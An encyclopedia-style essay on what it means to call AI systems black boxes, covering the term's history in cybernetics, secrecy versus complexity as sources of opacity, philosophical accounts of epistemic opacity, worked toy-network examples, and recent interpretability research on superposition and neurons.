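# Black-box AI systems: hidden workings and workings too complex to understand

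## What does it mean to call an AI system a black box?

In science and engineering, a black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the term covers two different situations. In the first, opacity by secrecy, the owner could show how the system works but declines to, as when a vendor sells courts a formula for scoring defendants and refuses to publish it. In the second, opacity by complexity, the owner withholds nothing, but the system is too complex to understand. Anyone can download certain large neural networks, read every number in them, and still be unable to follow how they turn a question into an answer. An order to publish would let critics examine the vendor's formula, but it would not make these networks any easier to understand, because they are already public.

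### The term before AI

The idea of a black box is older than the name. In 1921 the circuit theorist Franz Breisig described electrical networks solely by the equations that relate the voltages at their terminals, regardless of what lay between them. The name caught on during the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures. The historian Peter Galison traces the term's popularity to them.

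In a footnote added to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that named the study of control and communication in animals and machines, Norbert Wiener called "black box" and "white box" expressions "of not very well determined usage". He defined a black box as a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input voltage, but whose structure the observer need not know. He defined a white box as apparatus built to a known plan to produce a relation between input and output chosen in advance.

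Wiener used the two words to describe a procedure for imitating an unknown circuit with a combination of known ones. The same random electrical noise is fed into the unknown circuit and each known one. The unknown circuit's output is then multiplied by each known circuit's output, and the product is averaged over time. Each average gives the share that the known circuit should have in the combination. The combination does what the black box does, but Wiener remarked that its internal structure "may be vastly different", so a good imitation is not evidence of the black box's mechanism.

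W. Ross Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the black box problem. An engineer is given a sealed box, may apply any voltage or shock to its input terminals, and must deduce what he can about its contents from the output terminals. The problem came from two practical cases. In one, a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide without opening it whether to return it for repair or scrap it. In the other, an engineer had complicated telephone machinery that was in working order and that he could not take apart without good reason. These cases resemble the two senses that the term now has in AI only loosely, because researchers, unlike the telephone engineer, can take a downloaded network apart as often as they like.

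The engineer's evidence is a record of inputs and outputs over time, which Ashby called the protocol. In one invented entry, the experimenter pushes a switch marked K and a steady hum rises from 240 to 480 cycles per second. With a long enough protocol, the experimenter can check whether the same input in the same state always leads to the same next state. If it does, the experimenter can write down a full table of the box's behaviour. Ashby argued that anything anyone can learn about the box is a recoding of the protocol.

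The table does not determine the wiring. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that any given behaviour can come from indefinitely many relay circuits, and Ashby drew three that conduct current when, and only when, two relays are both on. He also described two machines with no physical parts in common. One is a heavy wheel that turns in liquid at the end of a spring. The other is a circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If an engineer matches their values and starts both from rest, they give the same readings for any sequence of inputs.

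By the 1960s, treating something as a black box was a deliberate method with its own mathematics. In *A General Black Box Theory*, Mario Bunge (1963) set out a scheme for any physical, biological or social system that exchanges something with its surroundings. He called the theory "superficial" because it leaves out both the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli and responses. He wanted to find out what a purely external approach can and cannot do. Predicting a response from a known rule is usually a well-posed problem, but inferring what kind of system produced a record of responses often is not, because infinitely many mechanisms may fit.

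In cybernetics, an investigator can treat a system as a black box even while knowing how it works. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, gives the example of a city's air pollution. An investigator can estimate the carbon dioxide that leaves the city from the total fuel that enters it, and tracing the fuel to each building would lengthen the calculation without changing the answer much. Software testers do something similar when they compare a program's outputs with its specification without reading the source code. Cyberneticians used "black box" to describe an investigator's choice to study only inputs and outputs, whereas current writing about AI uses it, usually as a complaint, for a system whose workings the investigator cannot see or cannot understand.

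### Secret algorithms

The law professor Frank Pasquale did much to popularize the complaint about black boxes with *The Black Box Society* (2015). The book draws on two everyday meanings of the term: a recorder that logs data in a plane or car, and a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. Pasquale argued that companies and government agencies record the public ever more closely, while the public has little idea how they turn the records into credit scores, search rankings and watch lists.

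Pasquale described several ways of keeping a black box closed. Real secrecy uses a barrier, such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people to keep information private, as when a bank employee is forbidden to reveal customers' balances. Obfuscation is used when secrecy has failed, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. He called the result opacity and defined it as "remediable incomprehensibility".

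Incomprehensibility is "remediable" when a firm has created it, because the law can make the firm undo it. Pasquale warned that disclosure rules may provoke more complexity, since financiers had responded to such rules with more complicated transactions, and he wanted regulators to limit complexity that brought no substantial gain in efficiency. For technology companies, however, he judged complexity "not as important as secrecy", because the engineers at Google, Twitter and Facebook were at least working with a fixed body of information. That was a reasonable view of search and news feeds in 2015, but it fits large language models badly. A company's own engineers cannot explain in detail how such a model arrives at an answer, so a court cannot compel the company to provide that explanation.

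### What there is to inspect

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score. Programmers write code that sets the general form of the function but leaves many of its numbers open. During training, a program sets these numbers by running the function on a large set of examples, measuring the errors, and gradually adjusting the numbers to reduce them. In a neural network, these numbers are called weights. The network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The intermediate numbers that the units produce for an input are called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay the same after training. The code that runs a language model may be short enough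 for a competent programmer to read in an afternoon, but nearly everything particular to the model's behaviour depends on the weights, which no programmer chose.

Observers differ in how much of a system they are allowed to access. Black-box access is permission only to send inputs and read outputs, which is what an ordinary chatbot customer has. White-box access is permission to read, and usually to alter, the weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers made a model and how people use it, such as its training data, code, documents and internal tests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access to it, though the developer may keep the training data and methods private.

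The terms "black-box access" and "white-box access" describe what a person is permitted to inspect. A person may have only black-box access to a very simple formula, or white-box access to a network too complex for anyone to understand. Such a network is transparent in principle, meaning that people can inspect every part of it, even if no one understands what they find.

### Two definitions, or three

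In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, defined a black box model as a function that is either "too complicated for any human to comprehend" or proprietary. Deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, tend to be black boxes of the first kind because each layer works on the output of the one before. Rudin and David Carlson (2019) repeated the definition almost unchanged in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* and contrasted black boxes with interpretable models, whose form lets people follow the reasoning behind each prediction.

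In an appendix, Rudin considered each half of the definition separately. If a model is complicated but not proprietary, people at least know its variables and mathematical form, and can try to analyse it part by part. If a model is proprietary but not complicated, outsiders may be unable even to send it queries. Rudin cited evidence that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a model of this second kind. Some models are both proprietary and complicated, sometimes deliberately. Rivals can easily reconstruct a secret model that has only a few terms, so its owner has a reason to complicate it. Pasquale's financiers had a reason to complicate their dealings once they had to disclose them. Both secrecy and disclosure can give people a reason to add complexity, which makes it hard to deal with the two obstacles separately.

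Both halves of the definition are less precise than they look. "Proprietary" refers to ownership, but owners can publish what they own, and companies hold rights in many of the language models that anyone can download. Secrecy, rather than ownership, keeps observers from examining a system's workings, and a public agency can keep them secret as well as a company can. "Too complicated" has no agreed threshold. Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the field of use and cannot have an all-purpose definition. For data in meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous loans, she suggests that having a small number of terms is often a useful measure of a model's interpretability, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, give or take two.

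Jenna Burrell, a sociologist, described three forms of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). In the first, companies and institutions conceal their methods on purpose. The second, which Burrell called technical illiteracy, arises because reading code is a specialist skill, so most people cannot understand even published methods. The third arises because machine learning at a useful scale produces procedures that do not match the way people reason. These procedures are hard to understand even when the code is clear and each record in the data is legible, because the difficulty comes from how the code and data interact.

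Burrell's concealment covers nearly the same systems as Rudin's proprietary functions, and Burrell's mismatch with human reasoning covers nearly the same systems as Rudin's functions that are too complicated. Technical illiteracy has no counterpart in Rudin's definition, under which a function is too complicated only if it is beyond the comprehension of *any* human. A published formula with six terms is therefore not a black box by that definition, but it may still mean nothing to a defendant who never learned algebra. He needs someone to explain the formula, since the publisher has already disclosed all of it.

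Leaving the reader's training aside, secrecy and complexity can occur separately or together:

| | Simple enough for a person to follow | Too complex for a person to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | A proprietary risk score with few terms. Publication would let outsiders check it. | A closed language model. Publication would give outsiders the weights and a large research problem. |
| Open | A published rule list. A reader can work out any prediction by hand. | An open-weight language model. Anyone can inspect each weight; nobody can follow the whole computation. |

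Rudin reproduces a published rule list, which an algorithm called CORELS produced by searching data for if-then patterns. The first rule predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. If that doesn't apply, the second predicts arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third predicts it for anyone else with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. A 22-year-old with two prior offences therefore meets the second rule, and a 40-year-old with two meets none. Anyone can check these results or object to them, for instance because the first rule uses sex. Reading the list shows how the model reaches its prediction, but doesn't explain why people reoffend.

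A simple secret system and a complex one look alike from outside. During the 2018 California wildfires, Rudin and Carlson recount, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model. Residents who looked up the air quality could not tell whether the figure came from a simple formula or a deep network. Outsiders can only infer from indirect evidence that a secret system is simple, whereas they can examine an open system directly. When a developer releases the weights of a closed language model, more people can study it, but the model remains just as complex.

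### Two small networks with the same outputs

Two networks small enough to work through by hand begin to show how much inspection can add to a complete record of outputs. Each has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can be 0 or 1, and two units between input and output. The units apply a common rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, so negative sums become 0 and positive sums stay unchanged.

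Network A computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

Network B computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Input (x1, x2) | Activations in A | Output of A | Activations in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Both networks return 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A tester who has black-box access and may send only zeros and ones can try just four inputs, and the records for the two networks will be identical. But at (0.5, 0.5), network A gives ReLU(1) − 2 ReLU(0) = 1, and network B gives ReLU(0) + ReLU(0) = 0.

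The formulas show why the two networks disagree at (0.5, 0.5). A's output depends on the sum of its inputs, rising as the sum goes from 0 to 1 and falling back as it goes from 1 to 2. B outputs the absolute difference between its inputs. Anyone who reads the weights can therefore predict the disagreement without running either network.

More testing can still fail to distinguish the two networks. Suppose the tester can now send fractions between 0 and 1, and follows a plan that seems sensible: start from one of the four original inputs, vary one number, and restore it before varying the other. A and B agree on every such test. When x2 is 0, both return x1, and when x2 is 1, both return 1 − x1. The same holds with x1 and x2 exchanged. On a square with the four original inputs at its corners, the networks agree along every edge and disagree at every point inside. A single query inside the square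 would distinguish them, but the tester's plan never includes one.

Whether the difference matters depends on the use. If the inputs will always be yes-or-no facts, a user could swap one network for the other and never notice. Problems arise when somebody gives the system a kind of input that no one tried beforehand.

Weights have the opposite problem of distinguishing too much. Swapping the two units in B changes the list of weights but leaves the output the same for every input. So does doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight. Two lists of weights can differ in every entry and still describe the same function, much as Shannon's relay circuits could differ and still conduct alike.

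Each of these networks has eight numbers, counting the constants, and in a minute or two a reader can work out a plain description from them, such as "it returns the size of the difference". A language model with billions of weights does much the same kind of arithmetic, multiplying, adding and applying fixed rules. A person with white-box access can still recompute any of its outputs, but lacks a plain description of what it does. A model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards, yet reading one weight per second without sleeping would take about 220 years. The reader would probably understand the model no better afterward, since a single weight means little apart from the others.

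Exhaustive testing also becomes impossible. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 different inputs just ten tokens long. Any test protocol covers only a tiny fraction of them, and two models that agree on every tested input may differ on the untested ones in between, as A and B do. A researcher who has the weights of two such models can quickly see that the files differ. To learn how the difference affects their behavior, the researcher has to run experiments, as the engineer with the sealed box did, but can also read and change any number inside the models.

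## To whom is a system opaque, and about what?

A defendant who has never seen the formula behind his risk score and an engineer who has read every weight in a network can both complain of a black box, but they lack different things. Philosophers who try to describe the difference mostly start from a definition that Paul Humphreys wrote for scientific computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). Under that definition, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge, and an element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on how X could understand or justify the result.

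The same program can be opaque to a customer but not to its author, and it can stop being opaque to the customer over time. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it. Humphreys treats it as a relation between a process and an agent, and one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. He remarked that readers who wanted a notion of partial opacity could easily construct one.

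Humphreys added a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science were like this, because computers carry out so many steps so quickly that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them.

Both kinds of black box meet the weaker definition. The defendant does not know the terms of the vendor's formula, and the engineer does not know what most of the weights contribute to the output. Only complexity can make a system meet the stronger definition. If the formula has six terms, nothing in the defendant's nature prevents him from knowing them, and the vendor could list them in a letter. Burrell's technical illiteracy is not essential opacity either, because the defendant could learn algebra. A secret language model may be essentially opaque,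 but only because of its complexity. Whether any network is essentially opaque depends on what counts as impossible for a human being, which philosophers dispute.

### What each person needs to know

Humphreys did not give a general rule for which elements are relevant. He noted that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) develops the idea for machine learning. Zednik counts an element as relevant if a person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. People can explain the same output by citing the magnetization of hardware registers, the numbers in a network, or features of the world, such as an applicant's income. Zednik considers all of these explanations legitimate, but any one person can usually use only some of them.

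Zednik's example is a system that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will not repay. He borrows a scheme from Tomsett and colleagues that distinguishes six roles around such a system. Tellers enter the applicant's details, back-office staff use this estimate to make a decision, and the applicant is subject to that decision. Earlier borrowers supplied the records from which the system learned. Developers build and maintain it, and examiners, such as regulators, check whether it complies with rules on privacy, discrimination and fraud.

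Suppose a bank publishes the weights of the model it uses to assess loan applications. A teller needs to know what to enter for income, date of birth and address, and which output to pass on, and the weights don't help with that. An applicant probably wants to know which facts about her led the bank to refuse the loan. An examiner wants to know whether the system treats some groups worse than others, which she can't learn from any single weight. Earlier borrowers may want to know whether the bank used their records. The developers are best placed to use the weights, but they already had them. Publication mainly helps outside experts, who can then study the system on other people's behalf.

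Zednik points out that developers usually have access to a network's weights but are still often the first to ask for further explanation. Many deep networks learn to represent abstract features of their data, and these representations do not correspond neatly to individual weights. A developer who wants to know why the network made a mistake may learn more from a description of those representations than from the full list of weights.

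### One loan network, three analyses

Several different things about a system may be unknown. Suppose the bank's network takes 20 numbers about an applicant, passes them through two layers of 100 units each, and returns a risk score. It has 20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 12,100 weights, plus 201 constants, one for each unit in the two layers and one for the output. A person with a pocket calculator, spending ten seconds on each weight, could work out one applicant's score in about 34 hours. An engineer at the bank has every file, including the weights, the code, the training data and the logs.

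Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes the transparency of a whole model, of its components and of its training algorithm. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from an input and the model's parameters in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trained the model.

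Researchers still use these three levels, though not always with the same meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of models meant to be understandable to people, applies "algorithmic transparency" to the mathematical process that leads from input to output. The loan network is transparent in this sense because the engineer can inspect every multiplication. It does much worse on Lipton's version. Stein and Raidl (2026) recall in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that Lipton's complaint was that researchers do not understand the optimization procedures they use to train networks. A bank could therefore truthfully call its network algorithmically transparent in the first sense even if its engineers lacked the knowledge that the term originally described.

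The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with the data and machine used. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

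Creel also criticizes Lipton's test of simulatability, because stepping from one input to one output does not make a whole model transparent. A complicated program may have one very short path, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and a person who has followed it knows little about the rest of the program. If the test requires following every possible path, people can pass it only if they already have a map of how the parts work together. Creel considers it more useful to ask for that map.

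*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarizes Florian Boge's distinction between how a deep network learns and what it learns. The "how" is the way training changes the network in response to data. The "what" is the patterns in the data that the network has come to rely on, which may be patterns that nobody has noticed or named.

Applied to the loan network, the three analyses give the engineer a mixed report:

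| Analysis | Question | What the engineer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Can a person work through the whole model? | Only at 34 hours per applicant |
| Lipton | Does each part have an intuitive explanation? | The inputs do, but most of the units between input and output do not |
| Lipton | Is the training algorithm understood? | Every step of it, but not fully why it works |
| Creel | By what rules do applications become scores? | The arithmetic, but no rule short enough to state |
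| Creel | How does the code carry out the arithmetic? | Yes, and the program is short |
| Creel | What happened in this applicant's case? | Yes, if the bank kept the input and the version of the model |
| Boge | How did the network learn? | The sequence of changes to the weights, but not a full explanation of them |
| Boge | What did it learn about borrowers? | Very little without further experiments |

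The engineer understands the code and the individual run best, and for some applicants that is enough to explain the score. Suppose a teller enters a monthly income in a field meant for yearly income, and the network gives a reliable earner a poor score. The mistake is in the input, so an engineer could find it in the log of that run but not in the weights or the code. Creel gives a real case from astronomy, in which cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. Reading the program would not reveal that problem either.

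The engineer could also find out some of what the network has learned without reading any weights, by shuffling the addresses among past applicants, running the network again and measuring how much less accurate its predictions become. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the network relies on addresses. It would not show what the addresses stand in for, which might be income, ethnicity, the local job market or some mixture that has no name.

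### Is ordinary software any different?

Large programs written by people are also opaque by Humphreys's definition, which he wrote with such programs in mind. This raises the question of whether neural networks are special. A climate model joins submodels of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and programmers keep it working with kludges, local fixes with no basis in theory. Creel, drawing on the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg, argues that kludges may change which algorithm a climate model actually follows. In another of her cases, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey set up the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though people had written both packages and could read every line.

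The usual reply is that programmers design the parts of ordinary software to have meanings. The documentation for an integration function specifies what it accepts and what it should return. The cosmologists could recognize an error because they knew what a correct integration was. Nobody assigned a purpose to the 62nd unit in the loan network's second layer. If its activation goes up with age and down with income, no specification makes this right or wrong, so the engineer can only ask whether the network's final scores are any good.

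Creel argues that a large simulation is opaque because it has been added to over time, and that a smaller program of the same kind would be easier to understand. A neural network's units, however, are already tiny and simple, so a diagram of them and their connections explains very little.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes a field in which scientists can choose between designed and learned parts. A psychiatrist helping to build a model of brain images can choose features such as cortical thickness, and colleagues can dispute the choice by the standards of psychiatry. Alternatively, the system can learn its own features during training. These may predict well, but it is hard to work out how the system arrived at them or whether they reflect anything a psychiatrist would consider relevant.

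I think the reply succeeds, but it establishes a difference of degree.

A kludge has no meaning beyond making the program run, and everyone may have forgotten why a programmer added it. The loan network has some designed parts, including its inputs, output and number of layers. Researchers sometimes find that a unit in a trained network responds to something recognizable. The parts of ordinary software come with meanings, which can get lost as patches accumulate, but people have to discover the meanings in a network and may not succeed.

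### Müller's three levels

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts opacity by who lacks the knowledge and whether they could get it. Opacity is shallow when the people affected do not know how a system reached its output but the institution that runs it could find out. A bank that tells an applicant only that "the system has decided" creates shallow opacity if its staff could look up the reason. Müller treats shallow opacity as a matter of power and notes that it can arise with any use of data, even without AI. In standard opacity, the experts cannot explain a machine-learning system's output either, and further research may not help them.

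These two levels roughly match secrecy and complexity, though a bank may leave an applicant uninformed out of indifference rather than a wish to keep a secret.

Müller's third level, deep opacity, is opacity that even the best experts cannot remove. Müller's examples differ in subject from standard opacity because they concern what someone might extract from a body of data. For example, an earlier borrower might ask the bank whether anyone could identify her from its loan records after it had removed the names. A full explanation of the loan network would not answer her question. Analysts can test the methods they know on the data they have, but they cannot test methods that nobody has invented or anticipate every other dataset that someone might combine with the records.

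Müller's own remedies show that "cannot" depends on how people collect and release the data. In one scheme, each respondent secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. Suppose a bank asks a large group of borrowers whether they have ever missed a payment, and 30 per cent say yes. Half the group answered at random and half of those said yes, which accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points. The remaining 5 points come from the truthful half, so about 10 per cent of borrowers have missed a payment. The bank learns the rate, but a recorded "yes" is three times as likely to come from someone who has never missed a payment as from someone who has. No later analysis can recover the truth about one borrower from that answer alone, because the bank never collected that information.

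### In principle, for whom?

Writers often take "transparent in principle" to mean that people could understand an open network, not just inspect it. Whether people could understand it depends on their abilities.

One candidate is a human with unlimited time. In a 2004 book, Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step, and said the process would then become transparent. Creel makes two objections. Examining a long program could take more than a lifetime, so the process would remain opaque to any actual person. And someone who did finish might still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result. The loan network supports the second objection, because a person with a calculator can finish its arithmetic in 34 hours and still understand no better than before why the applicant got that score.

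Humphreys himself later quoted a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that supports Creel's objection. Weinberg imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and he asked how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in it. A person with endless time and paper could do any calculation a computer can, including any analysis of the tape, but would still need the concept of temperature, or some other concept that makes the numbers worth analysing.

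A human with tools is a more realistic candidate. Zednik takes Humphreys's "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given an agent's time, money and computing power. On that reading, techniques that make better use of these resources reduce the range of systems that are essentially opaque, although some may stay opaque whatever people try. Humphreys similarly conceded that the opacity of simulations would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by computer. He also distrusted arguments that rely on imaginary computers of unlimited speed, because scientists have to work with the machines they have.

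A reasoner with no limits on memory or speed would find nothing hidden in the loan network, because the network's weights and constants fix the score for every possible application. Creel mentions a limit on predicting programs called the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. That limit does not apply to the loan network, which has a fixed number of layers and always stops after the same number of steps. But the reasoner might have nothing useful to tell the applicant if every accurate account of her score is too long for her to hold in mind.

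Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that nearly all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. By "in principle" they mean that no human, whether user or developer, may be able to understand the system. They suggest that the mathematics may not be known yet, that humans may be unable to identify what the layers mean, or that a system may rewrite its own program while it runs. Missing mathematics is a temporary obstacle, and a complete log would record what a self-rewriting program did. The dispute is over whether humans with better tools could identify what the layers mean.

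Wood and Rebera also argue that machine-learning systems are opaque in principle because they determine part of their own programs, often without human oversight. But a model is not opaque just because a machine produced it. An algorithm produced the CORELS rule list by searching data, and anyone can read its three rules. Wood and Rebera themselves allow that small machine-learning models may be transparent because of their limited size and complexity. If so, much of the difficulty comes from scale, an obstacle that tools might reduce.

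In his later work, Humphreys argued that deep networks construct internal representations that scientists may be unable to translate into their own terms, and that humans could lose their central place in science as a result. Ratti accepts that these representations are hard to interpret but disputes the conclusion about humans' place in science, arguing that scientists keep meaningful control over other parts of the work and that control comes in degrees. His argument leaves open whether the representations are opaque in principle, but makes the answer less important for scientists. Doboszewski and Elder go further, arguing that scientists can sometimes establish that a method is reliable without examining its internal workings.

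Stein and Raidl make the most careful case for a permanent limit, arguing that some sources of opacity may be irreducible because removing them would fundamentally change how neural networks learn. But their argument is about training, and it might still be possible to explain a finished network even if nobody could fully explain how training produced it.

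## Why can a network be fully visible and still not understood?

Researchers who study a neural network have its exact equations, because the network consists of mathematics and code, whereas meteorologists work with equations that only approximate the atmosphere. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) concludes that researchers fail to predict networks mainly because the networks are hard to make sense of, and less because the theory differs from the network itself. The obstacles Nguyen identifies include the number of parameters, which can reach trillions, and the deep nesting of nonlinear functions. Other writers blame the way networks store concepts, or the way training produces the weights.

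### Size

A typical language model does about one multiplication per weight to produce each token. A person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 253 years to compute a single token of an 8-billion-weight model, and about 76,000 years to compute a 300-token answer. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but one that used 3 billion would still take the person 95 years per token.

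Other kinds of model also become unreadable when they are large enough. A decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A tree with 30 questions on every path has 2^30 endpoints, about 1.07 billion. Printed at 50 endpoints to a page, it would fill more than 21 million pages.

A person can still follow any single prediction from the tree by answering 30 questions and ignoring the rest of it, whereas almost any prediction from a network involves a large share of its weights. An applicant could learn why the tree refused her a loan, even though nobody could survey its whole lending policy.

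Size can't be the only cause, because the loan network is obscure with just 12,100 weights.

### Nonlinearity, and parts that nobody designed

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = cf(x) for any constant c. If the loan network's layers only multiplied and added, with no further rule applied to the sums, its score would be a linear function of the facts about the applicant, plus a constant. Algebra would reduce its 12,100 weights and 201 constants to one constant and 20 weights, one for each fact. An extra thousand of income would then change every applicant's score by the same amount.

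A rule such as ReLU prevents this reduction. Each unit is either off and returns 0, or on and passes its sum along. As long as the same units stay on, the network is equivalent to one formula with 20 weights. When a change in the inputs switches a unit on or off, a different formula applies. The network's 200 units have 2^200 possible on-off patterns, about 10^60, though its inputs can produce only a small fraction of them. The effect of income on the score now depends on the other 19 inputs. Even in the tiny network B described earlier, raising x1 increases the output when x1 is larger than x2 and reduces it when x1 is smaller.

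A nonlinear model can still be easy to read. The CORELS rule list is nonlinear, since three prior offences lead to a prediction of arrest at age 22 but not at age 30. Readers can follow it because it has only three rules, written in terms of age and offences. The loan network is harder to follow because it has 200 switches that nobody has named.

Programmers face a similar lack of names when they try to recover readable source code from a compiled program. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues making this comparison. It is a little too hopeful, because a network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code with named parts.

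### More concepts than neurons

Researchers usually call the units of a network neurons. They have tried to supply the missing names by labeling each neuron according to what makes it respond, but early attempts often failed. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

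A network may also spread one concept over many neurons, which researchers call a distributed representation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* tested this in AlexNet, another image model, by comparing individual neurons with principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations based on individual neurons were less complete and harder for people to interpret.

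The leading account of these findings was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. For example, three concepts can share two neurons. A cat might produce the activations (1, 0), a car (−0.5, 0.87) and a boat (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions 120 degrees apart. To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each current activation by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the two products and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. If the picture contains only a cat, the cat test gives 1. The car and boat tests each give −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network detects the cat and nothing else.

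If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two tests gives only about 0.5. The arrangement saves a neuron but causes some interference, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if the concepts rarely occur together. However, it makes the neurons harder to interpret one at a time. A person looking only at the first neuron can't tell a car from a boat, because its activation is −0.5 for both.

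*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a cat produces (1, 1) and a car produces (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts. This is not superposition, because there are only two concepts for two neurons, and measuring along one concept's direction gives 0 for the other concept.

If superposition is common, researchers have to find the directions before they can label them. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activations at one layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

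### The dispute over neurons in 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Superposition would require a later part of the network to recover the car from that combination of neurons, but on a second look, none did.

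Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, rather than neurons that responded to unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars, while a larger version had several for particular kinds.

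Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as two separate halves. Roughly 90 per cent of the halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures had developed from a single starting point. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing.

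Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and tradition names John as the Gospel's author.

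In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They found that facts are distributed across neurons, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them.

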